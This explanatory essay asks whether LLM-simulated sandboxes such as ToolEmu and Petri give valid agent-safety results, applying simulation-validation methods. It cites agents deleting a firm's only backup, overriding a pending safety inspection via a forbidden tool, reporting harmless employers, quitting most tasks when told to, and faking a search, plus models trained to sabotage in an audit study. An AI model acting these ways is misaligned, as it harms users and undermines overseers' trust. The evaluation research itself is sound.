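# How valid are language-model-simulated sandboxes for judging agent safety?

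## What a simulated sandbox is and what its results are used for

A simulated sandbox is a test environment for AI agents in which the tools never run. When the agent tries to send an email, move money or delete a file, a second language model writes the reply in place of the mail server, bank or disk. Often a third model reads the record afterwards and judges whether the agent did something unsafe. Researchers have tested agents this way since 2023, and results from simulated tests now appear in the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with new Claude models. It is hard to know how far these results hold for agents with real tools, because nearly everything the agent learns about its surroundings during the test is generated by another model and may be wrong.

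A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are functions with a name, a description and a list of arguments. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names the function and supplies the arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates its next step. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that this changes the safety problem, because a filter can block harmful text before anyone reads it but can't restore a file the agent has already deleted.

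### One run from start to finish

Suppose a small architecture firm has nearly filled its cloud storage, and the office manager asks an agent to free at least 300 gigabytes by evening. To test an agent on this case, an evaluator first writes a scenario that describes the task, the user, the tools and the starting circumstances. The agent has three tools, which list files, delete files and report how much space is in use. At the start, 1,960 of 2,000 gigabytes are in use. The evaluator can stop there, without creating any actual files.

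The agent first calls the listing tool. The test software passes the call to the tool emulator, the language model that stands in for the storage service, and the emulator makes up a file list. It might contain 140 gigabytes of renderings from 2022, 35 gigabytes of staff photographs, and a 210-gigabyte folder called "finance_backup" that nobody has opened for fourteen months. The agent deletes the renderings and then the finance backup, and each time the emulator replies that the deletion succeeded. The agent then asks how much space is in use. The emulator will give the correct figure, 1,610 gigabytes, only if it accounts for both deletions and subtracts correctly. The agent tells the office manager that the job is done.

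An environment's state is everything it has to remember between calls, such as which files are left, how large they are and who may delete them. A real storage service keeps its state on disk, while an emulator has only the text in its prompt, which can be sparse. The prompt in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) has three slots, for the user's query, the agent's action and a description of the environment, followed by the instruction "You only need to simulate execution and return the result." It has no separate slot for earlier replies, so details the emulator made up on the first call are available on the third only if the description of the environment includes them.

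In the last step, a judge decides whether the agent acted safely. The judge may be a person but is usually another language model, and it receives the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the replies. In the storage case, a careful judge would probably label the run unsafe because the agent deleted what may have been the only copy of the firm's accounts without looking inside the folder or asking first.

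Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, set out the same process in symbols. At step *n* the agent takes an action *a*ₙ and receives an observation *ω*ₙ, so that a run of *N* steps leaves the trajectory

*τ* = (*a*₁, *ω*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *ω*ₙ), with *n* = *N* at the last step.

The safety score is then *R*(*u*, *τ*), where *u* is the user's instruction and *R* is the judge. In a simulated sandbox, the emulator writes every *ω*. It also influences every action after the first, since the agent chooses *a*₂ after reading *ω*₁. If the emulator had not listed a finance backup, the agent could not have deleted it, and the same agent with the same instruction might have been judged safe.

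### Executable environments, and reasons to simulate

The alternative is an executable environment, where real or purpose-written software runs the agent's calls in isolation from live systems. For the storage case, an evaluator would set up a disk or a small storage program, fill it with files and connect the tools to it. The tools would then list the files actually stored, fail to delete a folder that doesn't exist, and calculate usage from the file sizes. Afterwards, the evaluator could check which files are gone without asking a model.

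That check can matter because a call that looks harmful may do nothing. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of tool-calling models, gives the example of an agent that filters candidates by a field missing from every candidate's record. A judge could reasonably count the call as compliance with a harmful request, but it would have no effect when run against real records. *Lumen-bench* therefore took tool calls from finished runs and replayed them against a representative state to see what changed.

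Some designs fall between using real tools and having a language model make up each tool's output during the run. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.4 built the tool modules for each scenario. During a run, the environment executes these simulated tools and updates a stored state, so the record of what they did is more than text written on the spot. In one run, an agent handling a building permit read that the fire-safety inspection was still pending but, under pressure from a simulated user, moved the permit to final closeout anyway. The environment recorded the state change and the agent's call to a forbidden tool.

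Li and colleagues sorted 40 published benchmarks for agent safety by how realistic their environments are. They placed 34 in isolated settings with real or structured tool interfaces, four in containers (sealed software environments with real tools) and one on live systems. Only one, ToolEmu, used a language model to emulate the tools. This count understates how much simulated sandboxes are used, because other researchers have reused ToolEmu in their own experiments and developers run simulated audits that are not fixed benchmarks.

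The most obvious reason to simulate a sandbox is to save time. Li and colleagues report that ToolEmu's approach takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. When Anthropic introduced its own simulated auditing tool, it said that conventional evaluations require work such as setting up environments and writing test cases and scoring code. It warned that a team able to test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. Adding a tool to an emulator means writing a description of it, so an evaluator can test an agent on hospital records or traffic signals without obtaining the software that a hospital or city uses.

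A simulated sandbox also makes rare situations easy to test. An agent might go months in ordinary use before it finds the only copy of a backup in a folder with a misleading name on the day the quota runs out, but the emulator can write that situation into its first reply. Simulation also lets researchers test harmful actions without causing real harm. The experiments in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gave subordinate agents malicious tasks, such as scanning a network for open ports, and tools that could advance them. The sandbox answered each call with a made-up reply in the correct format, so no packets or emails left the machine, and the run continued as though the call had succeeded. Real calls fail more often, so an agent that never meets an error message faces easier conditions than it would in deployment.

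### ToolEmu

Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu in 2023 and gave the approach its basic form. According to Li and colleagues, ToolEmu used GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools in 36 toolkits, with 144 test cases covering nine types of risk. The toolkits include ones for banking, Venmo payments, EpicFHIR hospital records, smart locks and traffic control.

The users in ToolEmu mean no harm, but their instructions leave out something important, as the office manager's did by not saying which folders the firm needs. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to grant Alice Smith delivery access to a building. The details are ambiguous, and an agent that proceeds anyway may let in the wrong person.

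ToolEmu can also run its emulator in an adversarial mode. Each test case lists what the instruction leaves out, which risks could follow and which actions would be risky, and the emulator uses these notes to create situations where the agent is more likely to fail. In the storage case, the notes might include the risk of destroying the only copy of a file, and the emulator would then put such a file in the list. This finds failures efficiently, but it also exposes the agent to far more hazards per task than it would meet in an ordinary office.

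Two language-model evaluators score the finished trajectory, one for safety and the other for how well the agent did what the user wanted. The second score is needed because an agent that refuses every task would score well on safety alone. Human raters judged about two thirds of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be real risks.

Researchers can keep some parts and replace others, which helps explain the reuse. Bonagiri and colleagues kept the 144 cases and the adversarial emulation but used the open model Qwen3-32B for scoring. They tested 12 models with and without an instruction to quit whenever they could not rule out bad consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, the instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.008 to 2.223, and the model quit 72% of the tasks.

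### Petri

ToolEmu works from a fixed list of cases and toolkits, while Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, leaves much more of the test design to a language model. The evaluator supplies a seed instruction, which describes in plain language the situation or behaviour to explore, and a model called the auditor plans the test from it. The auditor can write the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployed model receives from its operator), play the user, invent tools and write what they return. A judge model then scores the transcript. The first release included 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic tried on 14 models.

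An evaluator could describe the storage case to Petri in a sentence or two and let its auditor model make up the firm, the manager, the tools and the files. The auditor controls more than ToolEmu's emulator does, because it writes both the manager's messages and the tool results, and can adapt them to what the agent does.

If the agent stops and asks which folders it may delete, the auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else, perhaps a more impatient manager or a backup folder that looks more disposable. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, describes an auditor that "rolls back when the target pushes back", where the target is the agent under test. Evaluators can switch this feature off. When it is on, a Petri run is closer to a search for a failure than to a sample of how the agent usually behaves, and a bad transcript may have taken several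 attempts to produce. The current software ships with more than 170 seeds, allows up to 30 turns per conversation by default, and has the judge score up to 38 dimensions from 1 to 10, with a written justification for each.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. It also added a classifier that checks what the auditor is about to send and triggers a rewrite if the text looks implausible. Version 3 followed later that year, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. An add-on called Dish runs the agent inside the software that would surround it in real use, with the real system prompt and tool definitions. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, a few planning tools, such as to-do lists, do run, but Dish intercepts nearly every other call, such as reading a file or running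 a command, and the auditor writes the result. The auditor can also rewrite details such as the working directory so that they match the simulated machine.

Anthropic reports that it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. These assessments look for tendencies the developer does not want, such as deception or sabotage. The results go into a system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, lists comparisons made with Petri as one part of a larger "automated behavioral audit". According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the most recent card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, also draws on transcripts from such an audit. Outside the company, the UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would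 sabotage AI research.

### Four kinds of claim

People use results from simulated sandboxes to support four kinds of claim, and the four need different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim a sandbox result can support is that a failure can happen. One trajectory in which the agent deletes the finance backup is enough to show this. In Anthropic's first trials of Petri, models placed in fictional companies sometimes tried to report their employer for wrongdoing that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic considers individual findings like this informative regardless of the average scores.

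Results are also used to claim that one model is safer than another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in the automated audit, and better than Claude Mythos 5. With Petri 2.0, Anthropic advised reading the scores mainly as comparisons, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave, and that number is "largely arbitrary".

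Others do claim an absolute failure rate, meaning the share of runs, or of deployed interactions, that the judge labels unsafe. Jia and colleagues report an average of 47.1% across 12 agents. Li and colleagues cite 23.9% for the safest agent tested in the ToolEmu paper. If the storage agent deleted something important in 30 of 100 simulated runs, someone would eventually say that it does so 30% of the time.

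The last claim is that failures do not occur, or that the tests would have caught them if they did. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a claim like this by training three models to sabotage Anthropic, without training them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company.

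## How simulation science decides whether a model is valid

Each of these claims assumes that the sandbox resembles real use closely enough to support it. Engineers, planners and earth scientists had to test similar assumptions long before language models existed, because they simulate things that are hard to experiment on, such as air forces, factories and nuclear waste sites. Over several decades they have developed a standard practice for deciding when to trust a simulation. They usually call the simulation a "model", meaning a simplified version of a real system that runs on a computer.

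### Validity depends on the purpose

Simulation scientists validate a simulation for a specific purpose rather than trying to establish that it is correct in general. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, counts a simulation as valid if it is accurate enough for its intended purpose within its domain of applicability, the range of conditions where people mean to use it. Someone who uses one simulation to answer several questions has to validate it for each of them. A simulated sandbox could therefore be accurate enough to show that an agent can delete a backup, but not to estimate how often it will.

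*Verification, Validation, and Testing* (Balci, 1998) illustrates the practice with a road intersection in Blacksburg, Virginia. Drivers complained about long waits at rush hour, so the town hired consultants. They simulated three timings for the traffic lights and compared the average waiting times on 14 paths through the intersection. The simulation assumed that cars arrive at a constant average rate, which may be accurate enough for the evening rush hour. The same simulation would give wrong answers for 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., because the rate keeps changing during that period.

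Sargent wants developers to set the required accuracy before they start building, or very soon afterwards. Otherwise a developer who finds a gap between the simulation and reality can declare it small enough. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) complained that ecologists increasingly described their simulations as validated without stating any criteria. Rykiel adds that a simulation must be validated again whenever its context changes, although it stays valid for the old context.

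Testing can never cover every condition. Sargent counts a simulation as invalid if it is too inaccurate under any one set of conditions in its domain, but good results under many conditions don't guarantee good results under the rest. Balci points out that 1,000 successful tests may mean little, because they may cover only a small fraction of the inputs the simulation could receive.

### Assumptions, program, data and output

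A simulation can go wrong at several stages, so Sargent separates four checks. One of them, conceptual model validation, comes before any programming and examines whether the developer's description of the system rests on correct assumptions and is reasonable for the purpose. The Blacksburg consultants left out pedestrians, bicycles and emergency vehicles because they judged the effect on waiting times negligible. The same omission might be a mistake at an intersection beside a school. Law (2019), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, recommends going through the written assumptions one by one with people who know the system. At one such meeting about a transportation system, the experts found that a significant percentage of the assumptions the corporate sponsor had supplied were wrong.

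Verification checks that the program matches the description. When the light for lane 1 turns red in the Blacksburg program, the cars in lane 1 have to stop. If they drive on, the program has a bug, even if the assumptions are sound.

Data validity means that the data used to build and test the simulation are adequate and correct. Law gives the example of a car factory's maintenance department that reported machines as more reliable than they were, to make itself look good. A simulation built on those reports would overstate how much the factory can produce.

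Finally, to check operational validity, the developer runs the simulation and tests whether its output is accurate enough across the intended domain. In Blacksburg, this meant simulating the existing light timing and comparing the simulated waiting times with those measured on the road. Most of the testing happens at this stage, but a discrepancy found here may come from an earlier stage.

A simulation has to be checked as a whole as well as in parts, because Balci warns that errors small enough to accept in each part can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole. Balci also describes a "double validation problem" in which a comparison of outputs means little unless the developer also validates that the simulation and the real system received the same inputs. In a simulated queue, for example, the waiting times could match the real ones by luck even if the arrival rates were wrong. The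 inputs to a simulated sandbox include its scenarios, so even perfectly accurate tool replies would not make up for tasks that real users never bring.

### The main techniques

The simplest technique is face validity, in which people who know the system look at the simulation or its results and judge whether they are reasonable. Law describes a simulation of US Air Force personnel. Its developers ran it under the existing policy and showed the results to Air Force analysts and decision-makers. The analysts spotted discrepancies, and the developers improved the simulation over several rounds. This technique works well for catching gross errors. But experts don't know exactly what output to expect, or the simulation would be unnecessary, so they can miss an error that fits their misconceptions or object to a surprising result that is right.

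In a Turing test, the experts have the harder task of telling real output from simulated output without labels. If they succeed, they explain how, and the developers use the explanation to improve the simulation. Law reports that the developers of a freeway simulation showed its animated traffic next to an animation made from airplane footage of real traffic. If the experts can't tell real output from simulated output, confidence in the simulation rises, but only for the output they saw. Balci would repeat the test for each of the 14 waiting times in Blacksburg. The result also depends on the experts, since someone who has never seen the intersection could hardly pick out the real figures.

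A developer who has records of the real system can use historical data validation, which means building the simulation with part of the data and testing it on the rest. A good match shows that the simulation fits more than the data used to build it. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, found that the first comparison with the held-back data typically goes badly, and developers then adjust the simulation until it fits. Because they have then used all the data for tuning, no independent test remains.

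In predictive validation, the developer records a forecast and later compares it with what happened. Rykiel considers the test strongest when the forecast comes before anyone has collected the data, because nobody can then tune the simulation to match. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked the forecasts of hydrological simulations, and none of the simulations had predicted the future accurately. Simulations that match past data well often make poor forecasts, usually because the developers misunderstood the system or did not foresee a change in it. Several of the simulations in the review relied on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

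Some techniques need no data from the real system. To test internal validity, a developer runs the simulation repeatedly with different random numbers and looks at the spread of results. The Blacksburg consultants ran theirs 30 times, with data from 10,000 vehicles. If the spread is wide, an apparent difference between two light timings may be due to chance. A simulation with a narrow spread is consistent, but it could still be wrong by the same amount every time.

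Sensitivity analysis means changing a simulation's inputs or parts to see how much the results change. If experts estimate a probability at 0.75, for example, Law suggests also running the simulation with 0.70 and 0.80. The developer needs a better estimate only if the results change a lot. Changing one factor at a time can mislead, because factors often interact. Sensitivity analysis can also expose a fault directly. Sargent expects the simulation to show the same relationships as the real system, so in a traffic simulation, a longer green light for lane 1 should shorten the wait there.

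In an extreme condition test, the developer runs the model on unusual inputs for which the correct output is obvious. For example, a simulated factory with no parts in process should usually produce nothing. A wrong output reveals a fault in the model, but passing the test is weak evidence that the model is accurate under ordinary conditions.

Developers can also compare a simulation with one they already trust. Law describes a US defense supply center that was replacing an old simulation of its orders. The old simulation had come within 3% of the actual dollar total for 1996, and the new one came within 6% of the old one's total for 1998. Law reports reasonable confidence in the new simulation, but warns that two simulations can agree because they contain a similar error. This comparison also did not use the actual total for 1998, so if the old simulation was again off by 3%, and in the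 same direction, the new one could have been off by about 9%.

### When there is nothing to compare with

Sargent calls a system observable if people can collect data on how it behaves in operation. For an observable system, a developer can compare real and simulated output under several sets of conditions, using statistical tests or graphs. If the system is not observable, the developer can only explore how the simulation behaves, compare it with other simulations, and ask experts whether its output is reasonable. The developer then usually can't reach very high confidence in the model, because that requires several comparisons with the real system. Law contrasts a neighborhood bank, which anyone can watch closely, with a naval weapons system in 2035, for which the place of the battle and the enemy's weapons are unknown.

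Developers can use a similar existing system to help validate a model of a proposed one. Law's team worked for an aluminum manufacturer that was thinking of replacing its batch furnace with a continuous one. The team first simulated the existing furnace and came within 1% of its recorded monthly output. In this approach, the developer then changes the simulation to represent the new system. The more the two systems have in common, the more the match with the existing system supports the changed simulation, but no test completely validates the part that changed.

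A company that keeps records of an AI agent in use can compare them with test results. A new agent has no such records before release, and a rare disaster may not appear in anyone's records. In those cases, an evaluator has to argue from evidence about earlier agents or similar tasks.

### How close is close enough

Even with good data, someone has to decide whether a gap between simulation and reality matters. Law describes a US Air Force test agency that wanted to know how different logistics policies would affect a bomber wing's availability, the share of time its bombers were ready to fly. Over nine months of real operations, availability had been 0.9. The agency simulated the same nine months under the existing policy and got 0.873, a difference of 0.027, or 3% of the real figure. The agency accepted this difference because an availability of 0.873 would still have left enough bombers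 for the mission.

With 100 bombers, an average of 90 would be ready in reality and about 87 in the simulation. Both figures lead to the same decision if the mission needs 80, but if it needs 89, the simulation would show a shortage that doesn't exist. The error is proportionally larger for someone planning repairs, because the bombers were out of service 10% of the time in reality and 12.7% in the simulation, an overestimate of 27%. If a new policy raised availability by 1 percentage point, an error of 2.7 points could hide the improvement, unless the simulation was off by the same amount under both policies. The agency checked only the existing policy, so its check can't show whether that is true.

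The same thing happens with agents that rarely fail. An agent that acts safely in 99.9% of simulated runs and 99% of real ones fails ten times as often in real use, even though the two figures differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

A developer usually has only a limited amount of real data, so chance can lead to a wrong decision about whether a simulation is valid. Sargent calls the probability of rejecting a valid simulation the model builder's risk, and the probability of accepting an invalid one the model user's risk. Balci explains that a wrong rejection raises the cost of a project unnecessarily, while a wrong acceptance can be catastrophic if people base critical decisions on the simulation. For the storage agent, an evaluator who wrongly rejects a simulation might spend a few weeks building a test with real files. A wrong acceptance might lead a company to release an agent that deletes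 its customers' accounts.

The user's risk can be large when an evaluator checks only a few real tasks. Suppose a sandbox puts an agent's failure rate at 10%, but the true rate in use is 20%. The evaluator checks 20 real tasks and rejects the sandbox's figure if the agent fails at least five. This rule would reject a correct figure only 4% of the time, but the user's risk, the chance of accepting the wrong figure, is 63%. With 200 real tasks and a threshold of 28 failures, the chance of rejecting a correct figure stays about the same, but the user's risk falls to about 1%.

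*Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2005) shows that a standard statistical test is likely to accept an inaccurate simulation when the sample is small and to reject an accurate one when it is large. The test checks for any difference between the simulation and reality, and there is always a small one. Law therefore thinks it is more useful to ask whether the difference could change the conclusions.

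Setting an acceptable range in advance helps, but for a given amount of data, lowering one risk still raises the other. Let *λ* measure the disagreement between simulation and reality, let *λ*\* be the largest acceptable value, and let *P*ₐ(*λ*) be the probability that the test accepts the simulation. For a simulation beyond the limit, *P*ₐ(*λ*) is the user's risk. For one within the limit, 1 − *P*ₐ(*λ*) is the builder's risk. An evaluator who wants a user's risk of at most 5% has to set *P*ₐ(*λ*\*) = 0.05, and the test will then reject a barely acceptable simulation 95% of the time. More data makes *P*ₐ fall more steeply around the limit, so the test rejects fewer acceptable simulations.

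Balci adds another kind of error, solving the wrong problem. Law describes a military analyst who worked on a simulation for several months without talking to the general who had requested it. The general walked out of the final briefing after five minutes because the analyst had studied a different problem.

### Credibility and who decides

Law distinguishes validity from credibility because people can trust an invalid simulation or distrust a valid one. A simulation is credible when the decision-maker and other key people accept it as correct. The developers' reputation makes a simulation more credible, and an animation can too. In one of Law's examples, a newly promoted manager who knew nothing about a simulation of a candy packaging system saw its animation and declared, "That's my system!" The simulation gained credibility immediately, although an animation can look right while the assumptions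 behind it are wrong. A fluent, correctly formatted tool reply could similarly make a sandbox more credible to someone reading its transcript.

Developers often decide whether their own simulation is valid. Sargent thinks it is usually better to leave the decision to the users or, for large projects, to an independent third party. A third party also helps when the stakes are high. Developers know the simulation best, but Balci notes that they may fear that bad test results will damage their organization's reputation and lose it future contracts. Sargent prefers the third party to work alongside the developers from the start. Repeating all the tests after the simulation is finished takes a great deal of time and money, so at that stage Sargent would usually have the third party review the tests the developers already did.

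The US Department of Defense also requires accreditation, an official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific use. Law explains that someone has to take responsibility for relying on a simulation when large sums and lives may be at stake. The department's office for operational testing, DOT&E, requires the agency that runs a weapons test to accredit the simulations itself and set the criteria they must meet. DOT&E must also approve the agency's plan before the work begins. The department reissued its general rules on accreditation in September 2024 (DoD, 2024), and NASA has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its simulation standard (NASA, 2025).

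Some people have proposed adding up scores for different aspects of a simulation and accepting it if the total is high enough. Sargent objects that a simulation can pass and still have a defect that needs fixing, and that the score makes subjective judgments look objective.

### The objection that validation is impossible

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a simulation of a natural system, because such systems are open, meaning that things outside the simulation can always affect them. They compare a simulation to a person who promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person isn't home, because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete. A simulation's prediction can likewise fail because the developers left something out, and they may not be able to tell what.

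A correct prediction doesn't prove that a simulation is true either. If someone plans to stay home and work on a paper when it rains, finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining, since they may have decided to work on the paper in good weather. Different simulations can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel each other without anyone noticing. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that matching data can support a simulation to some degree but never establish that it is true. They expect the same to hold for many biological, economic and AI models. They see simulations mainly as a guide to further research, for example by showing where more data are needed.

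Rykiel replies that validation means showing that a simulation meets stated requirements for a stated use, not proving it true. A simulation can meet those requirements even if its internal mechanism is wrong. Parker (2020) develops this idea further in *Model Evaluation*. Developers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to test whether the whole simulation is true. Parker would instead test whether certain users, working with a certain method in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve a particular purpose with it.

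People can sometimes test a simulation directly by trying it on a sample of its intended uses. But they can't reasonably wait for a nuclear reactor accident to find out whether a simulation correctly predicts how radioactive material would spread. Parker suggests checking how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places. This gives weaker support if the land around the reactor is more complex than the land at the test sites. If the evidence is too weak for the intended purpose, people can use the simulation for a less demanding one. A climate simulation that can't reliably forecast a change to within a given margin may still show which changes are possible. Similarly, an evaluator who can't defend a failure rate estimated from a sandbox may still be able to defend the claim that the failure can happen.

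This reply is convincing about what "valid" means, but a simulation may still contain hidden errors that cancel each other out, and it may still become inaccurate when conditions change. Someone must also still choose the purpose and the required accuracy. Oreskes and colleagues point to researchers working on nuclear waste disposal who wanted their simulations to be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations themselves were adequate. A developer that sets the requirements for its own simulation has an obvious reason to make them easy to meet, which is another argument for involving an independent party.

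### Counterparts in a simulated sandbox

Evaluators can apply all eight techniques to simulated sandboxes, though some require records that only the company running the agent may have.

| Technique | Counterpart in a simulated sandbox | Real-world material needed |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | People who know the tools and their users read the scenarios and tool replies and judge whether they are reasonable | None beyond the readers' experience |
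| Turing test | People or language models try to tell test transcripts from deployment transcripts | Deployment transcripts |
| Historical data validation | The evaluator compares the emulator's replies with recorded replies that nobody used to build or tune it | Recorded tool calls and replies |
| Predictive validation | The evaluator records a forecast of the agent's failure rate before release and later compares it with the rate in use | Deployment records from after the forecast |
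| Internal validity | The evaluator runs the same scenario many times without changing the agent, emulator or judge, and measures the spread | None |
| Sensitivity analysis | The evaluator changes the emulator, the prompts or the judge and measures how far the failure rate moves | None |
| Extreme condition tests | The evaluator sends the emulator calls with obvious right answers, such as a request to delete a folder that doesn't exist | Only the tool's basic rules |
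| Comparison with other models | The evaluator runs the same tasks in an executable environment or with a different emulator | Working software, if the comparison uses an executable environment |

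## Whether the scenarios and simulated users resemble deployment

The scenarios and users in a sandbox are its input data, so Sargent's check on data validity applies to them. The measured failure rate will be wrong if the test includes situations that real users rarely create or omits ones they create every day.

### The mix of situations

An agent fails more often in some situations than in others, so its overall failure rate depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose an evaluator sorts everything the agent meets in deployment into kinds of situation. If *p*ᵢ is the share of deployed interactions that belong to kind *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the agent's failure rate in that kind, then the deployment failure rate is

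*F* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ.

The mix of high-risk and routine scenarios in a test set depends on who put it together, and it may not match the mix in deployment. For the storage agent, suppose a request is high-risk if carrying it out could destroy something irreplaceable, and the agent fails in 20% of high-risk situations and 0.1% of routine ones. If half the test scenarios are high-risk, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 10%. If only 0.5% of real requests are high-risk, the rate in deployment is 0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. The test result is about fifty times too high, even though every tool reply and every judgment was correct.

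The mix can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent fails in 10% of high-risk situations and 0.3% of routine ones. On the test set it fails about 5% of the time, half as often as the first agent. In deployment it fails about 0.35% of the time, 1.7 times as often as the first, because routine requests make up nearly all of its work. The second agent might still be the better choice if high-risk failures are much more serious than routine ones.

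### Reweighting

An evaluator who knows the deployment shares can correct for the mix by measuring the failure rate for each kind of situation, then averaging the rates, weighting each by that kind's share of deployment. In the example, this turns 10% back into 0.2%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggest the same approach for rare failures, oversampling conversations where a model is likely to misbehave and then correcting for the resulting bias.

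The correction is accurate only if the shares are. A company can estimate them from its logs, but logs are usually incomplete. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, had about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but their sample excluded business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The shares also change as people find new uses for a model or connect new tools to it. For many kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

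Reweighting also assumes that the test situations of each kind are about as difficult as the real ones. This is doubtful for ToolEmu's adversarial mode, where the emulator steers the agent towards failure. For example, an agent might fail on 20% of high-risk requests in the test but only 5% of high-risk requests in deployment, and no reweighting could correct that difference.

Small samples also make the reweighted estimate unreliable. In the example, routine requests account for half of all deployment failures, but an evaluator who runs 500 routine scenarios has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. The reweighted estimate would then be 0.1%, half the true figure. A single failure would raise it to 0.3%.

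Reweighting can't account for situations missing from the test set, because they have no measured failure rate to multiply by their share of real requests. Suppose 2% of real requests involve a shared folder that another company also uses, and no scenario does. The agent might handle all of these requests safely or none of them. If it fails on about 0.2% of other requests, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%. More runs of the existing scenarios would not narrow that range. A new agent makes the problem worse, because people will give it tasks they never gave its predecessor.

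### How evaluators make scenarios

Many evaluators write scenarios by hand, starting from a list of ways an agent could go wrong. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses three groups of tasks. In the first, the user is malicious. In the second, the user is harmless but someone has planted a malicious instruction in the material the agent reads. In the third, the user's harmless request is underspecified or could be carried out unsafely. Each group has its own rules for passing. For example, an agent passes a malicious task by refusing it, but it fails an underspecified task if it refuses instead of, say, asking for the missing information.

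Handwritten scenarios leave out whatever their writers did not think of, and writers tend to think first of malicious people. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) therefore gives agents that operate a desktop computer only benign instructions, in tasks where the harm becomes apparent only as the agent carries them out. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with an openly malicious user but in 85.7% of tasks with a seemingly benign one. An evaluator who tested only malicious requests would have counted it among the safer models. The 85.7% does not estimate how often the model behaves unsafely in everyday use, because the benign tasks were also built to contain a risk.

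Language models can produce scenarios much faster than experts can. For the tests that Jia and colleagues ran, experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. GPT-5.4 then generated 100 more candidates for each kind, and a filter kept 60. Every kind of risk therefore has 67 scenarios, for a total of 1,072, regardless of how often it comes up in real use. The filter also limited how many scenarios came from similar fields or used tools in similar ways. This gives better coverage, but real work is repetitive, and an office assistant may spend most of its time on a few kinds of request. In every run, another model also played a user who put pressure on the agent. The average failure rate of 47.1% depends on all these choices. Agents failed more than 60% of the time on several kinds of risk, such as gradually drifting away from the original task, so a different mix of risks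 would have given a different average.

Generated scenarios are also limited by the examples they start from and by how well the generating model represents the way people work. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) instead describes a method that starts with benign instructions for ordinary tasks and alters them until a computer-using agent does something harmful that the user did not intend. The people checking the results had to discount cases where the altered instruction directly asked for the harmful behaviour or heavily implied it, because the search could otherwise have succeeded by turning a benign request into a harmful one.

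A third method is to collect real situations in which earlier models failed. OpenAI does this for the "challenging prompts" in its system cards. Most are ordinary chats rather than agent tasks, but they are useful here because Williams and colleagues could compare the results with the rates in real use. The figures below are for GPT-5.4.

| Kind of disallowed output | Unsafe responses to challenging prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 responses |
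|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

No single factor converts the failure rate on challenging prompts into the rate in real use, because the first is about 60 times the second for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence. Sexual content was the most common problem in real use but came well behind harassment and violence on the challenging prompts. The challenging prompts produced no extremism failures, although some occurred in real use.

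The challenging prompts were not much better at showing whether a new model would be safer than the last. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half from one GPT-5 model to the next. The prompts correctly showed whether the rate rose or fell in seven. Three of the six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score. Replaying a representative sample of real conversations with the new model gave the correct direction in 12 cases.

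Building tests from past failures also favours new models over old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two earlier models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attacks, which it says is expected because the attacks were designed to work on earlier models. A collection of past failures also can't include one that no earlier model had. For instance, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which its predecessors had not done.

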